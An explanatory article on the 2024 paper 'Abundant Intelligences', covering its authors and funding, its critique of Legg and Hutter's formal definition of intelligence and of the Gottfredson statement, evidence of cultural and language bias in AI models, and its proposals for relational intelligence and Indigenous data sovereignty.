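# "Abundant Intelligences: Placing AI within Indigenous Knowledge Frameworks" by Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez

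## The article, its authors and the research program it presents

*Abundant Intelligences: Placing AI within Indigenous Knowledge Frameworks* (2024) is a journal article by Jason Edward Lewis, Hēmi Whaanga and Ceyda Yolgörmez about the theory of knowledge behind artificial intelligence (AI). They trace many of AI's failures to a narrow Western idea of knowledge and intelligence, and propose to rebuild the field's foundations on Indigenous knowledge systems. Much of the article describes the international research program, also named Abundant Intelligences, through which they intend to do this. The program began in 2023 and has funding until 2029.

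The journal AI & Society received the manuscript on 3 May 2024, accepted it on 1 October and published it online on 19 October. According to Massey University's repository record, the print version appeared in April 2025 in volume 40, issue 4, pages 2141 to 2157. The article is free to read under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and the sharing of adapted versions.

"Abundant Intelligences" sets out a research program. The authors explain their position, their method and the outcomes they expect, but report no experiment, survey or prototype of their own. Their data statement reads, "No data has been used in this article."

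### The authors

Lewis, the lead author, is a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal, where he holds a research chair in computational media and what he calls the Indigenous future imaginary. He is Hawaiian and Samoan. He began his career in Silicon Valley. That experience led him to ask how a people's worldview affects which technologies they discover and develop, according to *Indigenous-Led AI* (2023), a profile by the New Frontiers in Research Fund, the research program's main funder. He has since worked for more than twenty years as an artist and technologist on computing and its cultural implications, particularly for Indigenous communities.

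Whaanga is a linguist and a professor at New Zealand's Massey University, where he belongs to the Māori knowledge school, Te Pūtahi-a-Toi. He co-directs the program with Lewis. His earlier writing on the subject includes *AI: A New (R)Evolution or the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples?* (2020), whose title suggests how warily he came to the project. Yolgörmez, the corresponding author, is a postdoctoral fellow with the program at Concordia. In 2021 she led a workshop on Indigenous AI with two of Lewis's earlier collaborators.

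Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez are not enthusiastic about AI as it stands. "We're not boosters," Lewis told The Eastern Door in *Making space for Indigenous AI*. He expects AI to arrive whether or not Indigenous people take part, and thinks ignoring it would leave them worse off.

### Three terms

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge. Lewis and colleagues use the plural, "epistemologies", to mean particular theories of what counts as knowledge and how people gain it, check it and pass it on.

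Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez follow a United Nations fact sheet in defining "Indigenous". The definition covers peoples who maintain historical continuity with societies that existed before European colonizers arrived, who have strong and lasting links to the territories where they live, who have distinct social, economic or political systems, and who have their own languages and cultures. The first criterion fits the program's team, whose members come from 16 Indigenous communities in New Zealand, North America, the Pacific and Africa. It fits some of the earlier work less well, because Michelle Lee Brown, the local coordinator of the workshops from which the program grew, is Basque, and the Basque homeland is in Europe.

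Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez use "Indigenous knowledge system" to mean a body of knowledge that develops out of the circumstances of a specific Indigenous people and has produced well-tested, long-lasting practices that help a community thrive. People often carry this knowledge in oratory, performance, ceremony and shared grieving or celebration, as well as in writing. The authors hold that Indigenous epistemologies include the scientist's cycle of observing, forming a hypothesis and testing it, and that stories, songs and dance also transmit knowledge rigorously between generations.

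This definition excludes any body of knowledge that has served its community badly, so it cannot be used as evidence that a given practice works. A reader who wants such evidence has to look for it case by case.

### The earlier work

Lewis and colleagues present their program as following a short series of publications. The first, *Indigenous Knowledge Systems and Pattern Thinking* (2017, though Lewis and colleagues date it to 2016), is by Angie Abdilla, an Indigenous consultant on technology and culture, and Robert Fitch, a non-Indigenous roboticist. It started from a one-day workshop in November 2014, where twenty Indigenous children from a Sydney primary school built Lego robots and programmed them to cross a chalk map of Aboriginal Sydney and its neighbouring nations. Abdilla and Fitch then discussed Songlines, the routes across Australia that Aboriginal people hold in song and that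 serve as maps, as law and as an ethical framework. Abdilla compared the strict oral transmission of this lore to code, and Fitch saw a parallel with robots that must share trusted and relevant information from past experience. The workshop tested a way of teaching, and Abdilla and Fitch reported that the children were keen to continue. It did not test their suggestion that Songlines could improve the design of robots.

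*Making Kin with the Machines* (Lewis, Arista and colleagues, 2018) replied to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ito had called for "extended intelligence" and criticized treating people as tools, but the four essayists objected that he still put human flourishing first. They proposed a wider "circle of relationships" that could include AI, and drew on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to describe what such relationships might be. Archer Pechawis, who wrote the Cree section, reported that most of the guests at a dinner with mostly Native friends opposed the idea, some vehemently. Keith Goulet, a Cree knowledge keeper whom he consulted, would accept an AI as kin, "but with a proviso". Pechawis also wrote that for him the main question about AI was what cultural values and assumptions its developers hold. The 2024 article takes up that question on a much larger scale.

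In 2019 Lewis, Abdilla, the historian Noelani Arista and ʻŌiwi Parker Jones organized two workshops in Honolulu. The first, on 1 and 2 March, was an extended brainstorm, and the second, from 26 May to 1 June, was a residency for writers and artists. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group grew out of these workshops. It lists 35 participants, most of them from Indigenous communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific.

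The result was the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), a deliberately mixed collection of design guidelines, essays, poetry, artworks and descriptions of prototypes. "Protocol" here means the customary guidelines by which a community starts and maintains relationships, including those with animals, rocks and wind. The contributors chose not to speak with one voice because they held that no single Indigenous perspective exists. But they shared a worry that the "Western rationalist epistemologies" behind AI were too limited to deal on their own with the entities that future computing would create. The quoted phrase also appears in the article's first pages.

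The working group describes the program as an outgrowth of these explorations. Lewis and colleagues call it the first comprehensive attempt to rethink and prototype AI through Indigenous epistemologies alongside accomplished AI researchers. The 2020 collection already contained prototypes, so the program is new mostly in its scale and its inclusion of AI researchers.

### The program and its funding

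The grant came before the article. Full applications to the New Frontiers in Research Fund's *2022 Transformation Competition* were due by 21 September 2022, for grants starting in March 2023. The research program runs from 1 March 2023 to 28 February 2029, according to its website, so the authors sent their manuscript to the journal fourteen months after the work began. The Eastern Door, a newspaper in the Mohawk community of Kahnawake, interviewed Lewis and reported that the article outlines the research and writing the team had done for its successful application.

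That origin explains much of the text. Large parts are in the future tense, and the article has a section on anticipated impact and a frank list of risks in place of results. The fund had asked for an interdisciplinary approach that was novel, "world-leading" and potentially transformative, and the authors make their case in similar terms. The team also had little to report yet. Lewis told the newspaper that they had spent most of the previous year "putting the plumbing in place", meaning hiring staff and writing policies.

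The main grant is worth nearly C$23 million over six years, close to the competition's maximum of C$24 million (C$4 million a year). The program was one of six projects that the fund chose. The fund requires a mid-term review and may end a grant early if the review goes badly.

Three further funders have added smaller sums:

- Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council gave a Partnership Grant, which the authors acknowledge alongside the main one. A report from a New Zealand research project, Tikanga in Technology (2025), puts it at 3 million dollars. These are probably New Zealand dollars, because the same report gives 26 million for the main grant.
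- The MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy, awarded Concordia US$500,000 in 2023 for the program, over three years and seven months.
- New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, MBIE, is contributing NZ$1 million through Massey University, from June 2024 to May 2028, to support the country's part in the work.

When the University of Hawaiʻi announced the main grant in April 2023, the team had 37 co-investigators and collaborators from eight universities and 12 Indigenous community organizations in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. The program's website later gave the number as 48. Most of the original team were Indigenous. The program's local research groups, called Pods, work with nearby Indigenous communities.

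Three research questions guide the program:

1. How can researchers adapt existing advanced computational methods and integrate them into Indigenous knowledge systems?
2. How can they develop new computational practices, within Indigenous contexts, that help Indigenous communities flourish?
3. How can they use what they learn to steer AI in general toward a more humane future?

The first question is about bringing AI into an Indigenous knowledge system on that system's terms, and the article's subtitle also places AI "within" Indigenous frameworks. The second is about what communities need. Only the third is about how Indigenous knowledge could influence the AI that everyone uses. The title of the grant application emphasized that influence, promising to expand artificial intelligence "through Indigenous Knowledge Systems". The program is committed both to bringing AI into Indigenous knowledge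 systems and to changing AI through them, and these aims call for different evidence. A tool that serves one Hawaiian or Māori community well would help to answer the second question but would not settle the third.

### An epistemology problem

Lewis and colleagues state their thesis in the article's first sentence, that the AI "industry–academic complex" has "an epistemology problem" rather than an ethics problem. Lewis had been using the line since at least 2023, when he told his funder, "We don't have an AI ethics problem, we have an AI epistemology problem."

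If AI has an ethics problem, its makers have a sound idea of what they are building but fall short in how they build or use it. Better rules, closer review and fairer data would be the natural remedies, and the basic design could stay. An epistemology problem starts earlier, with designers' assumptions about what knowledge and intelligence are, which determine what a system can register at all.

Lewis's example is the assumption that a system's user is an individual who puts personal well-being first. He argues that a designer who starts from this assumption will fail to see trust, care and community, which he regards as fundamental to how intelligence works. To add an example that is not Lewis's, suppose a lender's scoring model wrongly turns down too many applicants from one group. An ethical review might correct the error rates. Someone who suspected an epistemological fault would ask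 why the model treats each applicant as a separate unit with a credit record and cannot represent relatives who would share the debt.

The authors do not intend the slogan to excuse the industry from moral criticism, though it might seem to when read in isolation. They warn that AI will entrench economic inequality, make surveillance inescapable and systematize racial injustice if nobody addresses its blind spots, and they later describe its epistemic and ethical failings as inextricably linked. They hedge their claim about the causes, attributing the failings "in part" to "certain" Western rationalist epistemologies that exclude many ways of knowing about the world. From this they conclude that such epistemologies cannot provide a sufficient foundation for a concept of intelligence, much less for an attempt to replicate it.

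Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez present Indigenous knowledge systems as "one way" to rebuild that foundation, which leaves room for others. They also think the work is urgent and want it done while AI is still at an early stage, before mistaken assumptions about how people behave and interact become part of the systems societies run on.

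## The critique of how AI defines intelligence

Lewis and colleagues do not number the steps of their case against current AI, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems show systematic bias against people who are not white, male or Western, and they cope badly with the variety of human social life.
2. Part of the cause is the narrow theory of knowledge that AI's designers work from.
3. That theory treats intelligence as a property of an individual, which a tester can measure apart from the individual's relationships and culture.
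4. So the theory cannot provide a sufficient foundation for AI.

The conclusion also requires the premise that relationships and culture are part of intelligence, not merely the surroundings in which it operates. If this premise is true, the conclusion holds even if biased systems have some other cause, but evidence about biased systems cannot establish the conclusion without it. The argument is therefore partly conceptual and partly causal, and each part needs its own test.

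### Five assumptions

Lewis and colleagues connect the theory to the failures through assumptions that they find in the way engineers design and deploy computing systems. They list five:

- The user is an individual.
- The individual puts her own well-being first.
- Culture is a by-product of something more basic.
- Text and context can be separated.
- The only useful knowledge is instrumental, meaning knowledge that people produce by rational methods as a means to some end.

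Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez trace these assumptions to Descartes' separation of mind from body, to monotheistic beliefs about the end of the world and the afterlife, and to the habit of forcing experience into binary terms so that a computer can process it. They cite no study of engineers or of particular systems to support the list.

Today's language models predict each word from the words before it, so in one sense they depend entirely on context. But the context that matters in an oral tradition includes who is telling a story, to whom, where, and with what right to tell it, and a transcript usually leaves most of that out.

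### A formula for intelligence

Lewis and colleagues remark that most AI researchers do not worry about defining intelligence. One 2016 definition they quote describes it as what enables an entity to "function appropriately and with foresight". They answer that nobody can say what is appropriate without a deep understanding of the culture in question.

Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez mainly criticize a more exact definition, from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Legg and Hutter collected informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted what these had in common and turned the result into mathematics that would apply to any machine. In words, the definition reads, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

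Lewis and colleagues place this work in the community that studies artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and warn in a footnote that researchers usually treat the AGI argument as esoteric. That description was already doubtful in 2024, when AGI had become one of the dominant visions of the field's future, and it is plainly out of date now. AGI's new prominence makes their choice of target look better. Legg and Hutter have both recently been senior researchers at Google DeepMind, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes, so the definition comes from people near the centre of the industry.

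Legg and Hutter picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's only goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Its score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
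- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which the authors call its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, a rule for producing the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
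- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for most.

No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition and leave a practical test for later work.

Suppose an agent manages a simulated field, with K = 2 and V = 0.8, and a simulated fishery, with K = 5 and V = 0.4 (the numbers are made up). The field adds 2^(−2) × 0.8 = 0.2 to the score and the fishery adds 2^(−5) × 0.4 = 0.0125, so these two terms of the sum total 0.2125.

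Suppose also that the field's reward was for crop yield, and that a designer changes it to reward soil renewal, leaving K at 2. An agent whose skills suit high yields might earn only 0.2 there. The field's contribution falls to 0.05 and the total to 0.0625. The agent hasn't changed, but its score has dropped by about 70 percent because the designer made a different judgement about what it means to farm well.

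Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the environment fixes the goal, because it determines when the agent receives a reward. They concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate "goal system" to interpret the state of the world and hand out rewards. Lewis and colleagues think much of the question of intelligence lies in this kind of interpretation, in the norms that give some actions more value than others.

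There is a good reply to the farming example. The full sum covers every environment a computer could simulate, including the field that rewards yield, the field that rewards renewal, and countless others, so nobody has to choose between them. Legg and Hutter say this avoids defining intelligence with respect to any particular culture, though they add that it does not entirely remove the problem.

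The remaining problem is the weights, because an environment's K depends on the reference machine. A program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Take an agent that earns 0.8 in the field that rewards yield and 0.2 in the field that rewards renewal. If the program for the first environment is 2 bits long and the program for the second is 5, the two environments add 0.20625 to the agent's score. On a machine that swaps the two lengths, they add 0.075. Legg and Hutter knew that changing machines could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

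Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large the effect can be. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then give this environment almost all the weight. AIXI now scores close to 0, and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1.

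They also proved that some choice of weights brings any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, as close to the top score as one likes. Hutter had helped invent the measure, and he and Leike now described it as "entirely subjective".

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that people should regard them as unnatural. But they could not point to a natural machine, and the best-known attempt to find one had failed. The theorem shows that mathematics alone cannot settle which environments deserve weight, and to that extent it supports the complaint that definitions of intelligence contain hidden value judgements. It does not show that ordinary reference machines favour Western ways of farming, or anything else Western. Lewis and colleagues do not cite the theorem, although it would have supported their critique better than some of the evidence they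 use.

Critics can also object to the weights without drawing on Indigenous philosophy. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports relating intelligence to performance in decision making, but rejects using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, to justify giving simple environments more weight.

### Property of an individual

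Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as "a property of an individual who is interacting with an external environment", and say that practically all proposed definitions share this feature. Lewis and colleagues give them some credit, because they see a definition that depends on the interplay between agent and environment as close to their own view. But they object that Legg and Hutter take the agent as already complete, leaving out the relationships that it was born into and that formed it.

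Lewis and colleagues go too far when they say that such definitions disregard cultural and social conditions. Legg and Hutter write, "Naturally, culture is a part of the agent's environment", and one of the definitions they build on refers to success within a person's "sociocultural context". Their formula includes culture in the environment, μ, but it scores only the agent, π, and averages over every μ. Culture can therefore affect how well an agent does without being part of what is intelligent, which is the position Lewis and colleagues reject.

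A defender of Legg and Hutter's definition might let the agent, π, stand for a family or a whole village, since the definition puts no limits on what goes on inside an agent. This would meet the complaint about individualism if that means a focus on individual people. It would not meet the objection that intelligence lies in the relationships themselves, because the village would still be one bounded unit pursuing one stream of reward.

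The assumption about instrumental knowledge is the easiest of the five to find in the paper. Legg and Hutter think it reasonable to call information "merely 'data'" and not knowledge if people cannot use it effectively for a number of purposes. A genealogy that a family recites to honour its ancestors might pass or fail that test, depending on who decides what counts as a purpose.

### Gottfredson's statement

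Lewis and colleagues also criticize the definition for its origins. They say that Legg and Hutter drew on a "mainstream" definition by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, and that her definition conceals a racist and eugenicist impulse.

The source is *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a public statement that 52 professors signed and The Wall Street Journal printed on 13 December 1994. Gottfredson wrote it in response to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and class in the United States. The first of its 25 numbered conclusions defines intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. The signatories also asserted that average IQ differs between racial and ethnic groups, with white Americans at about 100 and Black Americans at about 85. They offered no definitive explanation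 of the differences, but wrote that most experts thought environment was important and that genetics "could be involved too".

Lewis and colleagues report that Gottfredson sent the statement to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed, 48 refused and 31 ignored the request. Citing Tucker (2002), they add that only ten signatories could count as experts on measuring intelligence. Twenty had received money from the Pioneer Fund, which Lewis and colleagues describe as the main funder of studies meant to prove the genetic inferiority of Black people.

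The first three numbers match the history Gottfredson published with a reprint of the statement in 1997, but the word "ignored" does not. Her table lists the 31 as "not located before deadline". She and an assistant had faxed the invitations, and the deadline was the end of the same week.

The 48 refusals are also harder to interpret than the article implies. Only 7 people said they refused because the statement did not represent the mainstream, while 11 said they did not know enough to judge and 30 had other reasons. Among those who explained further, Gottfredson counted 11 who disagreed with the content and 14 who seemed to accept it but disliked the presentation or feared the consequences of signing. She organized the statement, so her sorting of the comments is not neutral. Even on her figures, 52 signatures from 131 invitations is a weak basis for calling something the mainstream.

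Legg and Hutter's formula would be the same without Gottfredson's definition. They derive their own definition from ten others, including those of Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test; David Wechsler, whose tests are still widely used; and the American Psychological Association. Gottfredson's appears only afterwards, among eight more that they compare with the definition they have already adopted.

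Legg and Hutter do draw in part on the same school of psychology. They cite the 1994 statement to support the claim that standard intelligence tests all measure roughly the same thing. They also quote Gottfredson's idea, from another paper, that intelligence is the ability to deal with complexity, and call a test that formally measures complexity the "most natural" path. Another of the eight additional definitions is by Arthur Jensen, who signed the statement. The article is right that there is a connection, but it is wrong to say that their conception "relies heavily" on a framework of racial hierarchy.

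"Abundant Intelligences" also understates Legg and Hutter's caution by saying that their only disclaimer was that they did not completely agree with Gottfredson. They warn in their introduction that an intelligence test may unintentionally reflect the race, gender, culture or class of whoever made it. Later they say that a truly objective comparison of scores across cultures may be impossible.

### Intelligence as a way of ranking people

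Even if AI's definition of intelligence owed more to the history that Lewis and colleagues describe, that would not refute it. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. Lewis and colleagues take much of their history from Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). Cave writes that the misuse of the concept "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise", and he takes no side on whether the science of general intelligence is valid.

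Cave asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for. Aristotle held that those who lacked reason were slaves by nature. This argument had limited influence during the Christian centuries, when people prized piety above mental ability. Europeans later revived it to justify colonial conquest, judging the peoples they conquered mentally unfit to rule themselves or their lands. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to measure mental ability to decide who should have children.

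Binet designed his 1905 intelligence test to find children who needed special education, not to rank everyone. American psychologists in the eugenics movement used it to rank people. During the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits, and one of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to place "the Nordic race group" at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. His work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences had no basis.

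The historical charge holds up only as a warning about how a measure of intelligence might be used. Legg and Hutter count it as an advantage that their measure places all agents on a single scale, and for more than a century people have used single scales of intelligence to tell others that they deserve their position. This history is a reason to ask who would apply Legg and Hutter's scale and for what purpose, but it is not evidence about whether the scale measures anything.

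### Testing the causal claim

The studies of bias that Lewis and colleagues cite date mostly from 2017 to 2020, before the language models that most people now mean by AI. They cover topics such as word associations, scores that predict reoffending, and decision tools used in government.

Later studies have nevertheless supported the claim of bias. *FairI Tales* (2025) tested language models on 85 Indian identity groups, including tribes. When scenarios hinted at a stereotype without naming a group, some models supplied the popular stereotype more than 70 percent of the time. In an example from *IndoBias* (2026), a model labelled the Korowai, a people of Papua, "lawless" and the much more numerous Sundanese "law-abiding".

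Models are also much less capable in some languages than in others. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests common sense in more than 100 languages, and part of it uses the same questions in each language. On that part, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 percent in English and 32 percent in Ekpeye, a language of Nigeria. GPT-5.4 scored 99 percent in Peruvian Spanish and 28 percent in Ekpeye, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79 points lower in Ekpeye than in Finnish. Newer models have since replaced all three.

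A narrow epistemology may cause such gaps, but a shortage of online text is a simpler possible explanation. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asked eight models 100 questions about Nigerian statistics in each of several languages. The leading models did best in English, then in Nigerian Pidgin, then in Hausa and Igbo, which were about level, and worst in Yorùbá. This order follows how well each language is represented online. Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá each have tens of millions of speakers, so the difficulty evidently comes from a shortage of online text rather than of speakers.

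The comparison holds each model's design constant, including whatever its makers assume about intelligence, yet accuracy falls when the question is in Yorùbá rather than English. That favours missing data as the immediate cause. The pattern is only suggestive, however, because the comparison covers so few languages. Two smaller models that developers had adapted to Nigerian languages also did far worse than the leading ones, so adapting a model to a language does not by itself supply the facts.

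Lewis and colleagues could reply that building a mind from whatever people have written on the web is itself a decision about what counts as knowledge, and that it disadvantages peoples who carry their knowledge in speech, song and practice from the start. This is plausible, but it makes their causal claim harder to test, since any shortage of data would then count as an epistemological failing. A fair test would be to see whether more and better data closes the gaps while the underlying idea of intelligence stays the same.

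*ELR-1000* (2025) comes close to such a test. It used recipes in ten endangered Indigenous languages of India, and measured how well models translated them with and without information about the local context. Without that information, Gemini replaced star fruit with bamboo shoot and left out the mortar and pestle. Every model improved when given the context, but Gemini still added a chopping board, which cooks in these communities almost never use.

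Substituting bamboo shoot for star fruit is a mistake by anyone's standard, and better information can correct it. The chopping board is a different sort of error, because the model fills in a Western kitchen by default. More capable models should make fewer identification mistakes, but greater capability does not determine whose kitchen to assume when a recipe does not specify one.

*AfriNORM* (2026), a test of reasoning about African social norms, separately scores a model's pull toward supposedly universal common sense and its confusion of one cultural norm with another. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) argues that SimpleQA, a widely used test of factual knowledge, takes English-language archives as the standard of what is a fact. Even a perfect score on such a test would be no evidence of how a model handles knowledge that no archive holds. The recent evidence supports Lewis and colleagues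 better on the narrower point of whose standards the field uses to judge success than on what makes models fail.

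## What the authors propose instead: relational intelligence, abundance and a way to build with them

### Relational intelligence

Lewis and colleagues propose relational intelligence in place of the self-contained agent. In their view, intelligence arises from relations among people, other beings, land and culture, and an individual takes part in it without owning it. They quote the Blackfoot scholar Leroy Little Bear, who compares the human brain to one station on a radio dial, deaf to the animals, rocks and trees broadcasting on the others.

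The article makes at least three separate claims under this heading:

- Relations form an individual's intelligence, because every agent is born into a web of them.
- Intelligence belongs to the relations themselves.
- A community decides what counts as intelligent.

Few psychologists would dispute that relations form an individual's mind, and Legg and Hutter could accept it without changing their formula. The claim about communities concerns what the word "intelligent" means, and it could be true even if individual brains did all the thinking. Only the claim that intelligence belongs to relations contradicts the view of intelligence as a property. Lewis and colleagues don't separate these three claims. They also offer no measure of relational intelligence, so an engineer could not use the article to tell which of two versions of a system had more of it.

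Similar ideas also exist outside Indigenous thought. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) lists Black feminist epistemologies, the southern African philosophy of ubuntu, complexity science and embodied approaches to cognitive science as other relational schools. Lewis and colleagues describe feminist AI as heading in a similar direction. They think Indigenous knowledge systems can add languages and protocols for dealing with non-human beings, and practices that communities have tried out in particular places over many generations.

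### Abundance

Lewis and colleagues use "abundance" to describe knowledge practices with three features. Regeneration means leaving more for future generations than the present one takes. Generosity means choosing methods that make it easier to share with the other beings in a place. Reciprocity means recognizing that people already have a relationship with those beings, and that each side has to work to sustain the other. The opposite is a "scarcity mindset", which they blame for extraction and exploitation.

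Abundance in this sense differs from having plenty. A farmer who exhausts the soil to fill a warehouse with grain has plenty for a year, but has taken more than she leaves. Similarly, a company that copied every recording of an endangered language would have more data, but would fail on reciprocity if the speakers got nothing back. A small collection could do better if the speakers chose what went into it and their grandchildren learned from it.

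The authors also use "abundance" more loosely, to mean the many ways humans and non-humans act intelligently and a plurality of possible futures. This sense is harder to apply, because almost any new design adds to the variety of intelligent systems. Regeneration and reciprocity are more useful tests, since a project can fail them.

### Advice for a taro field

The article's most developed example is a plan for soil care in Hawaiʻi that grew out of a pun. *Making Kin with the Machines* had suggested thinking of AI as ʻĀIna, a play on ʻāina, the Hawaiian word for land. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), the idea was that AI should be a relation that supports and nourishes.

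Lewis and colleagues base the design on aloha ʻāina (reverence for a living landscape) and ʻāina momona (the intentional cultivation of abundance). They want software that helps people make decisions about land, using Western soil science and the landscape history that Hawaiian cultural practices preserve. The software should support "reciprocal human–soil relationships", whereas existing agricultural AI, they say, focuses on "extractive productivity". The team also plans visual displays that combine Hawaiian and Western landscape data.

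They do not list such a tool's inputs or give an example of its advice, so this example is invented. A grower asks two software advisers what to do with a field of kalo, or taro. The first, designed to maximize yield, uses nutrient levels, rainfall, prices and past harvests, and recommends fertilizing and replanting at once. The second also uses information about what earlier generations grew there, which other fields share the stream, and what the people who eat from the land owe it in return. It recommends resting the field and leaving more water for the growers downstream.

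Some of these extra inputs have parallels in practice. Puni Jackson, who directs a nonprofit on Oʻahu, told American Indian magazine that kalo is "our genealogical elder brother". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) describes another developer's plan for tools that would monitor pasture and soil using indicators such as moon cycles and wind patterns.

A defender of maximizing could reply that the first adviser is merely short-sighted. Suppose continuous planting yields 10 tonnes in the first year and 10 percent less each year after that, while a plan with rest periods averages 7 tonnes a year. Continuous planting produces more over five years, about 41 tonnes compared with 35, but less over ten, about 65 compared with 70. An adviser that maximized yield over ten years would therefore rest the field too, without any idea of reciprocity.

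The water is a better test, because leaving it in the stream may never raise this grower's harvest, however far ahead the adviser looks. An engineer could add the neighbours' harvests to the quantity that the software maximizes, but then a large enough gain in the grower's own taro would outweigh any harm to them. If the grower has a duty to the neighbours, some trades should be ruled out however much the grower would gain. Software can handle this too, by treating the duty as a fixed limit, and engineers have long known how to optimize within limits. The new element would be where the limits came from and who had the authority to change them.

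The article also draws too sharp a contrast with Western methods. Western soil scientists already look beyond the next harvest, and the Hawaiian design relies on their work. SARE's *A Hawaiʻi Soil Health Index to Guide Farmer Adoption*, a project under an American grant scheme for sustainable agriculture, starts from 14 soil health indicators that earlier researchers had identified for Hawaiʻi and aims to relate the index to carbon storage as well as yield.

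### From ideas to working systems

Lewis and colleagues divide the program's work into three axes. In Integrations, the program looks for ways to combine Indigenous knowledge with the frameworks that AI researchers use. In Imaginaries, groups develop "future imaginaries", shared visions of the future used to motivate change in the present. They produce these in workshops, through art and other creative work, then turn them into speculative designs. In Intelligences, the program applies Indigenous perspectives to technical problems and builds prototypes.

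All three axes run throughout the grant, but the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group says the emphasis is on Integrations in the first two years, Imaginaries in the next two and Intelligences in the last two. On that schedule, the technical work becomes the main focus only in March 2027.

The Intelligences axis covers five areas:

- **Language.** Most Indigenous languages are endangered and have little digital text. The team wants training methods that work with small amounts of data, both to help revive the languages and to reveal problems that researchers working on English would not meet.
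- **Storytelling.** Oral traditions could help machines to understand stories in context. They could also inform interactive stories, where a fixed plot conflicts with the audience's freedom to act.
- **Environmental stewardship.** Indigenous land management could improve systems for restoring land and forecasting how ecosystems will change.
- **Multi-agent systems.** These are systems in which several programs, or programs and people, act together. The team wants agents that set goals by consensus and learn by observing how others behave.
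- **Socio-neuro AI.** This area draws on neuroscience to model how people use their social and cultural setting when they learn and make decisions.

Communities have the clearest practical need in language, but a good speech recognizer for a small language might work in much the same way as one for English. Multi-agent systems and socio-neuro AI are closer to the theory, because the engineer has to design relations between agents. The working group's description of the program lists every area except multi-agent systems, for a total of four. *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 conference paper by Whaanga, Witehira and colleagues, again lists five.

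For day-to-day work, Lewis and colleagues set out six steps, which they expect to overlap:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Listening to community members, knowledge holders and colleagues from other disciplines | Trust, and enough common ground to work together |
| Imagine | That common ground, along with art and other creative work | Visions of Indigenous AI, and ideas about where knowledge and computing could meet |
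| Formalize | Key concepts, principles and relationships from a knowledge system | Machine-readable representations, and ways to keep their use within a community's terms |
| Develop | The representations and other sources of data | Data sets, models and algorithms |
| Implement | Prototypes, and criticism from knowledge holders and other community members | Tested and revised systems |
| Integrate | A working system and a community's existing practices | Technology in local use, and people who can direct its future |

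In the soil example, "understand" might mean working alongside growers for a season before writing any code. The community helps decide what the problem is, whereas many AI developers start from a data set or a benchmark and ask users for their opinion once they have something to show them.

### Who controls the data

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to own and govern data about them or produced with them. Lewis and colleagues adopt two sets of rules to protect it.

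First Nations in Canada developed OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a community collectively owns its information and controls how others gather and use it. It can see data about itself no matter who holds it. It also keeps the data physically, or chooses who does, so that its rights do not depend on an outsider's goodwill.

CARE comes from an international network, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, and stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. It overlaps with OCAP on control but covers purpose more fully. A university could store a community's recordings exactly as OCAP requires and still use them for research that did not benefit the community, which CARE would rule out.

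Both sets of rules are easier to apply to a file than to a trained model. A community can demand the return of its recordings, but a model trained on them keeps some of what it learned, and removing one contributor's influence is difficult. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning needs a lot of data and that researchers have often collected it with little regard for the people it came from. They say they are developing new ways to manage data. They also make the Pods, the program's local research groups, responsible for explaining to participants how AI might use what they share.

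Even the word "ownership" is open to dispute. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports that Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, describes information as a living taonga, or treasure, for people to steward rather than own. Craig still wants the data to stay in Māori hands. A steward and an owner would both refuse to give it to a technology company, but a steward might also think that some knowledge should never enter a database.

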